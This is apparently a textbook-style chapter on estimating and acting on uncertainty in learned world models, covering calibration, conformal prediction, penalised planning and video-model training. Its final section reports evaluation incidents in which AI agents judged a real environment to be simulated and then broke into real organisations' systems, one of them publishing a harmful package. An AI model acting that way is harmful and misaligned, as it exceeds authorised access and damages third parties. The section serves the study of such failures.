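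For a die with $K$ faces, the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_i$ for each face. If $S$ is the total and $W$ is the weight of the prior, the doubt $u$ and the predicted probabilities are

$$u = \frac{W}{W+S}, \qquad p_i = (1-u)\,\frac{e_i}{S} + \frac{u}{K}.$$

With $W = 2$, the doubt is 0.01 when $S = 198$ and 0.5 when $S = 2$. If a three-sided die has evidence of 6, 2 and 0, the doubt is 0.2 and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. By this formula, DreamerV3's fixed 1% amounts to assuming evidence of 198 for every transition, including those the agent has never tried.

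If the agent could keep a table, $S$ would be the number of times it had tried that action in that state. A network has to generalise, and its predicted probabilities don't determine $S$, since totals of 8, 18 and 198 can all give the same three probabilities. Wen and colleagues therefore add a penalty for evidence during training. The network needs evidence to predict recorded transitions well, which limits the penalty's effect on them. Elsewhere nothing counteracts the penalty, so the estimated uncertainty should rise.

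The mathematical argument for this treats every transition separately, although a network shares its weights between them. It also implies that, after training, the doubt about a random event can't be lower than $K$ times the probability of the least likely face. For a three-sided die that lands on its faces 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the doubt stays at 0.3 or above however often the agent observes it, so doubt isn't a pure measure of epistemic uncertainty. With 32 faces, some will often have a probability close to zero, so the effect may be small in practice.

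#### From doubt to trust

The trust in one imagined step is $\tau = (1 - \bar u)/(1 - 0.01)$, where $\bar u$ is the average doubt over all the dice. Doubt never goes below 0.01, so the most trust a step can have is 1. The trust in a rollout is the product of the trust in its steps. Ten steps with a doubt of 0.05 leave

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.99}\right)^{10} = 0.66.$$

Two steps with a doubt of 0.40 leave 0.37, and later steps can't raise this, however familiar they look. This helps with the problem Berger and colleagues found, but only if the doubt rises before the rollout returns to familiar states.

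Trust affects both what the agent learns and what it does. In training, the agent computes the $\lambda$-return as before, but multiplies $\lambda$ at each step by the trust in that step. In the earlier two-step example, the return at the start was 1.45. If the first step had a trust of 0.5, $\lambda$ would fall from 0.95 to 0.475, and the return would be $0.525 \times 0.5 + 0.475 \times 1.5 = 0.98$, because the agent would rely less on the imagined reward and more on the critic. When the agent compares possible plans, it multiplies each imagined reward by the trust in the rollout so far, so a large reward at the end of a doubtful rollout has little effect on the comparison.

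#### How well does the doubt work?

Wen and colleagues compared doubt with seventeen other readouts on four base models, using eleven of the seventeen in each of two tests. In the first test, they opened a sealed room in a maze after training. They scored each readout by the probability that it was higher for a random frame of the new room than for a random familiar frame, so 0.5 is chance.

| Base model | Doubt | Entropy | Ensemble in the latent space | Best of the other readouts |
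|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Many readouts scored well below 0.5, meaning they ranked the new room as more familiar than the rest of the maze. Its walls looked like walls the agent had already seen, and the models made sharp predictions there. On DreamerV3, image reconstruction error scored 0.06, so it separated the two kinds of frame almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. All four results come from the same change to one maze, and a cluttered new room might have favoured different readouts.

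In the second test, the researchers replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones and divided each readout's new value by its old one. Doubt had the largest ratio in all 16 combinations of base model and task. Its lead was large in some combinations but negligible in others, such as R2-Dreamer in the game Crafter (1.15 against 1.14). The ratio is also a poor measure of reliability, because a readout that always rises from 10 to 11 would detect every change but have a ratio of only 1.1.

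In tests on a simulated cheetah, the doubt measure crossed its alarm line before all 20 consecutive falls, by a median of four steps, while entropy raised no alarm. If the falls were independent, 20 out of 20 would support a detection rate above about 86% with 95% confidence. But they come from one base model and one task, and the count doesn't include false alarms. In the maze, the alarm went off on 25 of 29 walks through the new room and missed the other four.

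In the navigation case, the researchers repainted half of a dead end after training and ran the same agent twice. When the agent could act on its doubt, it turned round after three frames with its doubt above the alarm threshold and reached the goal in 190 steps. Without that ability, it took 362 steps. This is a single pair of runs, and the test favored the rule of turning back when in doubt. The walls had not moved, so the agent's knowledge of the layout was still correct, and turning back helped only because the repainted area led nowhere. If the goal had been beyond the new paint, the same rule could have kept the agent away from it.

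In a broader test in Crafter, the agent imagined eight futures at each step and chose one using a score that either included or left out trust. Over 50 runs of 1,000 steps, including trust reduced deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per run, or about 7%.

Doubt is also on a different scale from error. During one training run, the doubt about the next step fell from 0.194 to 0.093, while the prediction error fell to about a twenty-fifth of its starting value. Without calibration, a trust of 0.66 therefore does not mean that the rollout has a 66% chance of being right.

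### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Among all the predictions to which it gives 80%, about 80% should come true. To test this, researchers divide the predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

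where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin.

For example, a model might make 600 predictions with 90% confidence, of which 480 are right, and 400 with 60% confidence, of which 240 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first group and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error is $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$. Overall, 72% of the predictions are right. If the model gave 72% confidence every time, its calibration error would be zero, but the agent could no longer tell the better predictions from the worse ones.

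The Brier score takes both properties into account. It is the average of $(q - y)^2$, where $q$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The model with two confidence levels scores 0.198, and the one that always gives 72% scores 0.202. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a model can't improve its expected score by stating a probability other than the true one.

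The usual test for numerical predictions is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall within a stated range. If errors follow a bell curve and the stated standard deviation is right, 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the prediction and 95% within two. Singh ran this test on the ensemble in a follow-up to the Robotic World Model. Predictions on which the ensemble's members disagreed more usually had larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps, where 1 is a perfect match in order. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected.

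One cause is that the software feeds the ensemble's average prediction back to every network at each step. Suppose three networks predict that the robot moves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres per step. If each continued from its own predictions, they would put the robot at 9, 10 and 11 metres after ten steps. If all three start the tenth step from the average position of 9 metres, they predict 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1, so they disagree only a tenth as much. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. The five networks also share most of their structure, which limits how much they can disagree.

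The factor needed to correct the disagreement depends on the length of the rollout, so a designer can't use one fixed number. Singh fitted a separate correction for each length on nine recorded episodes and tested it on the tenth. This restored the 68% coverage but not the 95%. The study covers one robot walking in one way, with 200 seconds of data. Singh didn't train a policy, so the error's practical effect is unknown.

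### Uncertainty in video models

Large video models have billions of parameters, so training several copies is rarely practical. *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025), which presents itself as the first work on the problem, estimates uncertainty without access to a model's internals and separates the aleatoric and epistemic parts. It gives one estimate for a whole video, but a robot needs to know which parts of the picture are uncertain, because an error at the gripper matters and one in the background may not.

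*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces C³, a method that estimates a video model's confidence in each small part of each frame. A second network reads the video model's internal features and predicts the probability that the error in each part is below a chosen threshold. The researchers trained this network with proper scoring rules on recordings of robot arms. In one generated video, the robot picked up a carrot that appeared from nowhere, and C³ marked the area as uncertain.

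On DROID, a varied collection of robot recordings, the expected calibration error was 0.073 and the maximum was 0.174. The correlation between confidence and actual error, which should be negative because confidence should fall as error rises, was only −0.15. The method's confidence was roughly right on average, but it was poor at identifying the worst parts, nearly the opposite of what Singh found for the walking robot. In another comparison, C³'s confidence had a correlation of −0.36 with error, while the variation among several videos from the same model had a correlation of 0.42. Sampling several videos takes more computation, but it ranked errors slightly better.

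Mei and colleagues also changed the lighting, objects and background in a toy kitchen and recorded 50 new robot trajectories. They report only a small loss of calibration, with an expected error of about 0.10. But the theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution, so calibration may be worse under other changes.

Video models should also reproduce real randomness. If a model generates 32 videos of a fair coin toss and 29 show heads, every video may look realistic, but the model has the odds wrong. *CaliBench* (2026) measures this error as the total variation distance between a model's outcomes and the true probabilities, which is 0.41 in this example. It tested six video models, including Veo 3.1 and Cosmos3-Super, on nine scenes and found that their videos concentrated on too few outcomes. Many roulette videos could not be scored because they left the ball in an ambiguous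 place. An agent that planned with such a model would treat a chance outcome as nearly certain.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's predictions into ranges with a guaranteed rate of success, even if the model is poor. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The designer sets aside $n$ cases that the model did not train on and computes an error score for each. For a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

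$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

If the robot makes 19 test stops and the permitted failure rate is 10%, then $k = 18$. Suppose the 18th smallest error is 0.4 metres. When the model predicts 2.0 metres, the robot uses the range from 1.6 to 2.4. If the 19 old errors and the new one are equally likely to come in any order, the new one has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest, so the next stop has at least a 90% chance of falling within its range. For a failure rate of 1%, $k$ would be 20, which is more than the number of test stops, so the only range that meets the guarantee would be infinite.

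*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) states the general guarantee as $P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha$, which means that the true value $Y$ falls within the range $C(X)$ with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. The guarantee requires the test cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Informally, they have to come from the same process.

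The 90% is an average over possible sets of test stops and over situations. With only 19 test stops, there is about a 5% chance that the robot's threshold covers fewer than 77% of future stops. Designers can limit this risk with a stricter threshold. If the robot makes 80% of its stops on level floors, where the ranges succeed 95% of the time, and 20% on ramps, where they succeed 70% of the time, the overall rate is 90% even though the robot is too confident on ramps.

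Because of this second average, the guarantee can fail once the agent acts on it. If the robot judges from its ranges that a shortcut over the ramps is safe, it may come to make 80% of its stops there. The success rate then falls to $0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.70 = 75\%$, although neither the robot nor the floor has changed. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the same loss of coverage when harder cases become more common.

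*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) explains that an updated policy depends on past observations and also determines which observations the agent collects next, so the old and new cases are no longer exchangeable. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises the same concern about safety margins, because a robot with new margins moves differently and so may make different errors.

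Weighting the test stops can partly correct for this. In the example, the designer would give each stop on a ramp a weight of 4 and each stop on a level floor a weight of 1/4, to match the new mix. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends this approach to agents whose past data determine where they go next. Weighting can't help if none of the test stops were on a ramp. The designer also has to know how much more likely each situation has become, which *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) identifies as a serious practical difficulty when the inputs have many dimensions, as camera images do.

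Adaptive methods widen the ranges after a failure and narrow them after successes, so they don't need the weights. According to *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026), they keep the average success rate on target when the environment changes for reasons unrelated to the learner. But the agent sees outcomes only for the actions it takes, so a robot that always stops well short of the loading dock can reach its 90% target without learning whether its ranges are accurate at the edge.

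## Acting on an uncertain world model

An agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted value tends to pick one that its world model overrates. Suppose it compares 100 equally good plans, and the model's error for each is independent and follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model's predictions are right on average, but the plan with the highest prediction is the one with the largest error, and the largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5.

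The average overestimate grows with the number of plans compared, from 1.5 for 10 plans to 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. If the plans' true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, searching still helps, but only half the apparent gain is real. The best-looking of 100 plans then appears 3.5 better than the average plan but is actually 1.8 better.

The search also tends to choose plans for which the model is least accurate. Suppose 50 of the 100 equally good plans use familiar routes, where the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other 50 use unfamiliar routes, where it is 2. On average, the agent will overrate the best-looking familiar plan by 1.1 and the best-looking unfamiliar plan by 4.5, so it will almost always take an unfamiliar route.

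Researchers call this model exploitation. It also happens when an agent trains a policy inside its model, because each update makes the actions with the highest predicted returns more likely.

### Short rollouts, penalties and early stops

Model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which Janner and colleagues introduced in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), limits how long the agent relies on its model. The agent repeats four steps:

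1. It acts in the real environment and stores what happens.
2. It trains its world model on everything stored so far.
3. It draws real states from the store and runs the current policy inside the model for a few steps from each.
4. It trains the policy on a mixture of imagined and real steps.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, imagined steps often outnumber real ones by 5 to 20 times once the model is good enough. If each step has a 1% chance of error, most 100-step rollouts contain an error, but 95% of five-step rollouts don't. Short rollouts can still go wrong at the first step, but an MBPO agent that exploits such an error soon tries the overrated action in the real environment, and the recorded result helps correct the model.

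Dreamer is trained in much the same way. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extends MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the rollouts to that estimate.

An agent that has to learn from old recordings alone can't correct its model by trying things out. *MOPO* (2020) therefore subtracts a penalty from each imagined reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

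where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ the model's estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes the method as a single round of MBPO with penalised rewards.

For example, plan A might have a predicted value of 10 with an uncertainty of 4, and plan B a value of 8 with an uncertainty of 0.5. With a penalty weight of 1, A scores 6 and B scores 7.5, so the agent chooses B. It would choose A at any weight below 0.57.

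*MOPO* comes with a guarantee. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true value, $\hat J(\pi)$ its value in the model and $U(\pi)$ the total uncertainty it meets there. Assume that the model's error for any policy is at most $\lambda U(\pi)$. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest penalised value, then for every other policy $\pi$

$$J(\hat\pi) \ \ge\ \hat J(\hat\pi) - \lambda U(\hat\pi) \ \ge\ \hat J(\pi) - \lambda U(\pi) \ \ge\ J(\pi) - 2\lambda U(\pi).$$

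The first and last steps use the assumption about the error, and the middle one holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalised value. The learned policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that stays where the model is reliable. If the best policy passes through unfamiliar states, $U(\pi)$ is large and the guarantee is weak. The assumption is also hard to satisfy. In practice $u$ comes from an ensemble, which can greatly underestimate its errors, as it did for Singh's walking robot.

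MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues introduced in the same year, ends the imagined rollout instead. It computes the largest difference between any two networks' predictions,

$$d(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\, \lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a) \rVert,$$

and if this exceeds a threshold, the rollout stops with a large negative reward. For the warehouse robot whose networks predicted stopping distances of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 metres, $d$ is 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 would end the rollout there, while a threshold of 0.5 would let it continue without any penalty. On the wet floor, where all three networks were wrong, $d$ would still be 0.4.

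Later methods have made the cut-off less arbitrary or less abrupt. The Lucid World Model gradually reduces the weight of an imagined future. While a robot is running, UNISafe, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025), steers it away from situations where its world model is unreliable. UNISafe sets its cut-off by conformal prediction, according to Seo (2026) in *Robust Visuomotor Policy Learning in Uncertain World Models*. Seo also presents StressDream, which deals with randomness rather than missing data. It steers a video model towards bad but plausible outcomes of an action, so that a policy trains on those as well as the typical ones.

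### Seeking uncertainty in order to learn

An agent that can still collect data may want to add the uncertainty to the value instead of subtracting it. Plan A then scores 14 and plan B scores 8.5, so the agent chooses A and learns more.

Plan2Explore (Sekar et al., 2020) trains an exploration policy inside the world model and uses ensemble disagreement as the reward. The agent can therefore seek out places it expects to be informative before it has visited them. It needs no task while it explores and can later use the resulting model to learn tasks.

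Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble is a better reward than prediction error, because an agent rewarded for prediction error can keep watching an unpredictable object forever. Suppose a lamp flickers at random and is on half the time. If on is coded as 1 and off as 0, a network's average squared error can't fall below 0.25. But with enough data all the networks come to predict 0.5, so their disagreement disappears and the agent moves on.

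*Enter the Void* (2025) plans towards transitions the model is uncertain about when rewards are rare, and treats the policy mainly as a way to improve the model. Similarly, *Exploration Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025) used a video model's uncertainty to train an exploration agent, then trained the model further on the agent's recordings. Compared with training on recordings of random play, this improved image accuracy by up to 7.4 decibels, equivalent to reducing squared pixel error by more than 80%.

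Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, use disagreement among networks to guide exploration and to discard imagined rollouts. They add five small networks to DreamerV3 that predict features of the next image, and the agent earns extra reward where the five disagree. Before each policy update, a filter flags every imagined step whose disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the average for that step. It discards any rollout in which it flags at least a quarter of the steps (four of 16). Each step needs its own average because disagreement normally rises as a rollout gets longer.

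On a highway in the driving simulator CARLA, the agent earned a reward of 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3, and drove 502 metres instead of 391. Its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449, but about the same per metre driven. Exploration and filtering each helped alone, and combining them worked best. For some of the other tests, Liu and colleagues chose tasks on which DreamerV3 does poorly, so the average improvement across all tasks is probably smaller. Because the filter compares rollouts with each other, it would keep nearly all of them if the model were equally unreliable everywhere.

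### New ground or a known place

A mapping robot faces a similar choice in active SLAM, where it plans its route to improve both its map and its estimate of its own position. Cadena and colleagues describe a common procedure in which the robot lists possible destinations, estimates how useful each would be, drives to the best one and then decides whether to continue.

A robot can map a new area much more accurately if it first returns to a place it knows. Suppose it stands at the entrance to an unexplored wing, and its estimated position has a variance of 9. The first room is one leg ahead, and a place it already knows is one leg back. Each leg adds a variance of 1, and recognising the known place gives a position measurement with a variance of 1. If the robot goes straight in, its variance is 10 when it maps the room. If it goes back first, its variance rises to 10 on the way, falls to 0.91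 when it recognises the place, and is 2.91 when it reaches the room, after two extra legs.

If the robot's variance at the entrance had been only 0.9, the same detour would have brought it back to the entrance with a variance of 1.66, so its position estimate would have been less certain than before it left. The robot should therefore return when its uncertainty is large compared with what the detour adds. But it shouldn't wait too long, because a large variance makes it easier for a false loop closure to pass the statistical gate.

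The robot needs a common scale to compare the two kinds of benefit, and entropy is an obvious candidate. Returning to the known place reduces the entropy of the robot's position at the entrance by $\tfrac12 \ln(9/1.91) = 0.78$ nats. Mapping a new room with 100 cells, each equally likely to be free or occupied, reduces the entropy of the map by up to 69 nats. A robot that added the two reductions would almost always drive on, even though a poor position estimate would put the new room in the wrong place on the map. The designer has to give the position more weight or calculate how errors in the position estimate would affect the map.

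### Training robots on generated video

Training on physical robots is slow and can break things, so researchers have begun to train robot policies inside video models. The policy is usually a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. A separate network assesses whether the task succeeded in the generated video. If the video shows a successful grasp that would have failed in reality, an error researchers call a hallucination, training reinforces the wrong movements.

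*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduces errors in its video model's rollouts in three ways. The model always receives the first real frame of the episode along with its latest frames, which keeps the scene from drifting. Some of the rollouts start from recorded frames just before the point where the policy typically fails, rather than from the beginning of the task. This applies MBPO's idea of short rollouts from real states to the moments that decide the outcome. Finally, partway through training, the researchers record the improved policy in the environment and use the new recordings to update the video model.

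On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, this raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 69.5%. Reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO, with the same 2,500 recorded attempts per group of tasks, reached 44.6%, and WMPO, an earlier video-based method, reached 50.9%. The researchers also tested what each part contributed on two of the four groups of tasks.

| Attempts used to train the video model | Some rollouts start near failures | Success rate |
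|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | – | 50.0% |
| 1,500 by the original policy | yes | 75.8% |
| 2,500 by the original policy | yes | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the original policy, 1,000 by the improved one | no | 79.7% |
| 1,500 by the original policy, 1,000 by the improved one | yes | 82.5% |

Another 1,000 attempts by the original policy added 1.7 points, while 1,000 by the improved policy added 6.7. The improved policy reaches situations that the original rarely did, and the video model needs examples of them. Before the update, success in the generated video could keep rising while success in the environment lagged behind, which is consistent with the policy exploiting the model's errors. Even without the update, however, the policy achieved most of the total gain.

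The benefit carried over to physical robots. Across three tasks per robot, with 30 trials per task, average success rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka Panda arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise AgileX Piper.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, add a penalty like MOPO's. A network gives each eight-frame section of video a hallucination score $H$ between 0 and 1, and the reward $R$ becomes

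$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\, R.$$

With $H = 0.5$, an $\alpha$ of 0.3 reduces a reward of 1 to 0.85, and an $\alpha$ of 1 reduces it to 0.5. The researchers trained the scoring network on generated videos of recorded actions, which they could compare with the real camera footage. They then had people label 50 sections. The probability that the network scored a hallucinated section above a sound one was 0.94. The same probability for a standard measure of image quality was 0.31, so the hallucinated sections tended to look better than the sound ones.

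The formula can only reduce rewards, so it can't correct a success that the video wrongly shows as a failure. The training algorithm also limits the penalty's effect, because it subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every rollout in a group had the same hallucination score, the penalty would cancel out. It can therefore favour the more reliable rollouts within a group, but it can't reduce the influence of a group that is unreliable throughout.

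HaWMPO raised the average success rate on three groups of LIBERO tasks from 48.7% to 63.7%. WoVR, run without its video-model update, reached 60.9% in the same comparison. On a physical G1 robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, WoVR in 29 and the original policy in 27. Those differences could easily be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

### Little data and no data

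A convincing video doesn't show that a world model will lead an agent to good decisions. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tasks in which an agent generates a video for each possible action and picks the action whose video shows the best outcome. Regret was 0 for the best available action and averaged 1 for a random one. In a simulated task of pushing blocks across a table, decisions based on the most accurate 22% of videos had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. A video can match almost every pixel of the real scene and still put the block in the wrong place.

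The CURE method measures how often each action appears in the recordings. Suppose there are 10,000 recordings of similar scenes and 20 possible actions, so an even split would give each action 500 recordings. If an action has only 100, training can give each of them a weight of 5, so that together they count as much as 500. If an action has no recordings, there is nothing to weight, and the model's prediction for it is a guess based on other actions. The agent has to try that action and record the result.

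Very large weights make training unstable, so CURE sets a maximum. If the maximum is 10, an action needs at least 50 recordings. An action with 30 is 20 short, and one with none is 50 short. CURE distributes new trials in proportion to these shortfalls, in cases where the model predicts that its plan beats the action but the data can't confirm it.

The results on the block-pushing task fit this distinction. When 5% of the recordings departed from a default action, reweighting reduced regret from 0.25 to 0.17. When only 0.5% did, reweighting left regret at about 0.72, while 300 new recordings cut it from 0.73 to 0.29. The boundary isn't sharp, though, since reweighting helped even at 0.5% in two other settings.

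A wider search showed the same pattern. With 5% departures, scoring 128 actions instead of 16 reduced the ordinary model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30. With 0.5% departures, regret rose from 0.75 to 0.77.

Kim and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing 300 new recordings when data were scarce.

| Source of the new recordings | Regret afterwards |
|---|---|
| Actions with missing data | 0.30 |
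| All actions equally | 0.31 |
| The action the model ranks best | 0.34 |
| Where the model is most uncertain | 0.38 |
| The same policy as before | 0.38 |

Following the model's uncertainty, as methods like Plan2Explore do, worked no better here than recording more of the usual behaviour. Video models can have low uncertainty about actions absent from their training data. Counting recordings avoids that problem, but it requires deciding which scenes and actions are similar enough to count together.

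To decide when to act, CURE compares its plan with every fixed action $b$ by computing

$$C_b = G_b - \varepsilon\, \lVert w_b - w_\pi \rVert.$$

$G_b$ is the plan's predicted advantage over $b$, and $\varepsilon$ is the model's error on recordings held out of training. The weights $w_b$ and $w_\pi$ are how often action $b$ and the plan would be chosen, divided by how often the recordings contain those choices. A rarely recorded action makes the last term large, so the predicted advantage has to be large too. CURE trusts the plan if $C_b$ is above a small negative tolerance for every $b$. On the block-pushing task, the 22% of decisions that passed had a regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest.

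### Distrusting the sensor

If fog or a damaged lens spoils the camera image, the agent may do better to trust its model's prediction over the image. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues) measures surprise as the divergence between DreamerV3's prior and posterior, which is how far an observation changes what the model predicted. An agent with several sensors looks for the subset that produces the least surprise and ignores the others. Training prepares the agent for this by randomly switching sensors off.

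With a single camera, the agent checks how well its model can reconstruct each image. If the error is more than five standard deviations above normal, the agent tries to clean up the image. If that fails, it rejects the image and continues from its own prediction until it receives a usable image.

In simulated driving, the method held up better than the alternatives as noise increased. The single-camera version was also tested on Cosmos, a large video model, with 75% of the input frames corrupted. Rejection raised the average quality score of the generated video from 0.755 to 0.810.

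In the tests with several sensors, at least one always remained clean. This matters because low surprise means only that a reading agrees with the prediction. If a camera froze on an image of an empty road while the lidar detected a pedestrian, the lidar could be the more surprising sensor. The museum robots Rhino and Minerva had a similar weakness because they ignored readings that didn't fit their map. The single-camera check is less exposed to this problem because it reconstructs each image without using the agent's history, so it tests whether the image looks like the training images rather than whether the agent expected it. However, it could still reject a clear view of something new.

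### The cost of caution

A penalty on uncertainty can't distinguish a bad plan from a good one that the agent has rarely tried. In the example with a penalty weight of 1, the agent chose plan B, worth about 8, over plan A, whose value could be anywhere from 6 to 14. If A is worth 14, the agent gave up about 6 by choosing B.

This seems to happen in practice. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO should in theory make only safe improvements, but often fails to match expert performance even when the recordings contain it. Kim and colleagues tested a rule that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from each action's predicted value. Its regret was slightly higher than that of their ordinary planner, which already favoured commonly recorded actions (0.276 against 0.257 with 5% departures, and 0.146 against 0.126 with 25%). CURE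 is also cautious. On the block-pushing task with 25% departures, only 37% of decisions passed its test, although the ordinary model already chose almost perfectly.

The right amount of caution is also hard to find by experiment. Chen and colleagues report that too strong a penalty discards useful experience. On one group of tasks, however, the success rate was 64.0% with no penalty, 61.6% with a weak penalty ($\alpha = 0.3$) and 66.2% with a strong one ($\alpha = 1$). Success fell and then rose as the penalty increased, so some of these differences may be noise.

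The right amount of caution depends on whether the agent can try a plan and then switch back. Suppose the robot has 100 deliveries to make and can learn what plan A is worth from one trial. If A is worth 6, the robot loses 2 on the trial and returns to B for the other 99. If A is worth 14, the robot gains 6 on every delivery, or 600 in total. An agent that learns only from old recordings can't make that trial, so its penalty may rule out A permanently. The trial is a bad idea if A's worst outcome is a fall from the loading dock, because the robot could not then switch back to B.

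## How a language-model agent judges whether its environment is real

The warehouse robot could fall off the loading dock a thousand times in a simulator and start again, so how careful an agent should be depends partly on whether its environment is real. A language-model agent may have to work this out from text alone, and a practice network can return the same text as a company's actual servers, which makes the two environments perceptually aliased.

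The agent can use a Bayes filter with two possible states, "simulated" and "real", to judge its environment. Its prior comes from its instructions and its training, and each reply from the environment is an observation. The state doesn't change, so the filter needs only its correction step.

### Three observations

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. An agent's instructions describe a simulated exercise, and the agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 that they are right. It then makes three independent observations, each ten times likelier on real systems than in a simulation. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by ten each time:

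$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid o_1, o_2, o_3)}{P(\text{simulated} \mid o_1, o_2, o_3)} = \frac{1}{99} \times 10 \times 10 \times 10 = \frac{1000}{99}.$$

The probability of "real" is now 1000/1099, or 0.91. The result depends heavily on what the agent thinks a simulation can imitate.

| Observations so far | No simulation is a perfect copy | 9 of the 99 parts are perfect copies | Every simulation is a perfect copy |
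|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

If the agent assumes that a simulation would produce the same observations as the real internet, its probability of "real" stays at 0.01. In the middle column, the observations soon rule out the crude simulations but can't distinguish a perfect copy from the real internet, so the probability of "real" never rises above 0.10.

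The arithmetic is correct in all three columns, but an agent also has to choose the right prior for a perfect copy and count its evidence properly. That prior should be very low, since a tester can easily fake one website but not the whole internet. If all three observations came from the same security certificate, they would count as one, and the probability would reach only 0.09.

### Three incidents in security tests

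Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes agents that misjudged whether their environment was real. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs of its security tests and found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to find information that the testers had hidden on another machine. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to say that the models did not "escape", because the environment was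 already connected to the internet.

The three models treated the evidence differently. Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry. It had noted early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it decided that the environment was staged. It based this on two observations: the security certificates came from genuine authorities that it didn't recognise, and the computers showed the year as 2026. The date was poor evidence, because a model's training data end before people use it, so it should expect unfamiliar dates on real systems too.

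An internal research model also first assumed that its targets were part of the exercise. It later noticed that a machine it had broken into had no connection with the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

In July, Anthropic thought the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, since only the newest of the three stopped. It also cautioned that these were isolated incidents rather than a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and saw different evidence, and that alone might explain why they behaved differently.

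### Replaying the decisions

In September, Anthropic published a longer analysis that revised this account. Anthropic replayed the models from chosen points in the records, sometimes after editing the evidence. The internal model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays that began where it had recognised a real company. Its original stop may therefore have been luck, and that leaves little support for the idea that newer models behave better.

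The analysis also included an incident from January involving an early version of Opus 4.6. That model never called its environment simulated, but it assumed that the machines it found belonged to the exercise. It had tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software kept the task running.

To measure how the models interpret their evidence, the researchers showed each output from the Mythos 5 run to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the record. These copies labelled 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly done so only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. The comparison is uneven because the copies had to answer the question, while Mythos 5 often didn't address it. The copies also weren't given the assurance that everything was simulated, but that assurance should affect only the agent's prior, and therefore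 its conclusion, not whether a single output is evidence for or against a real system.

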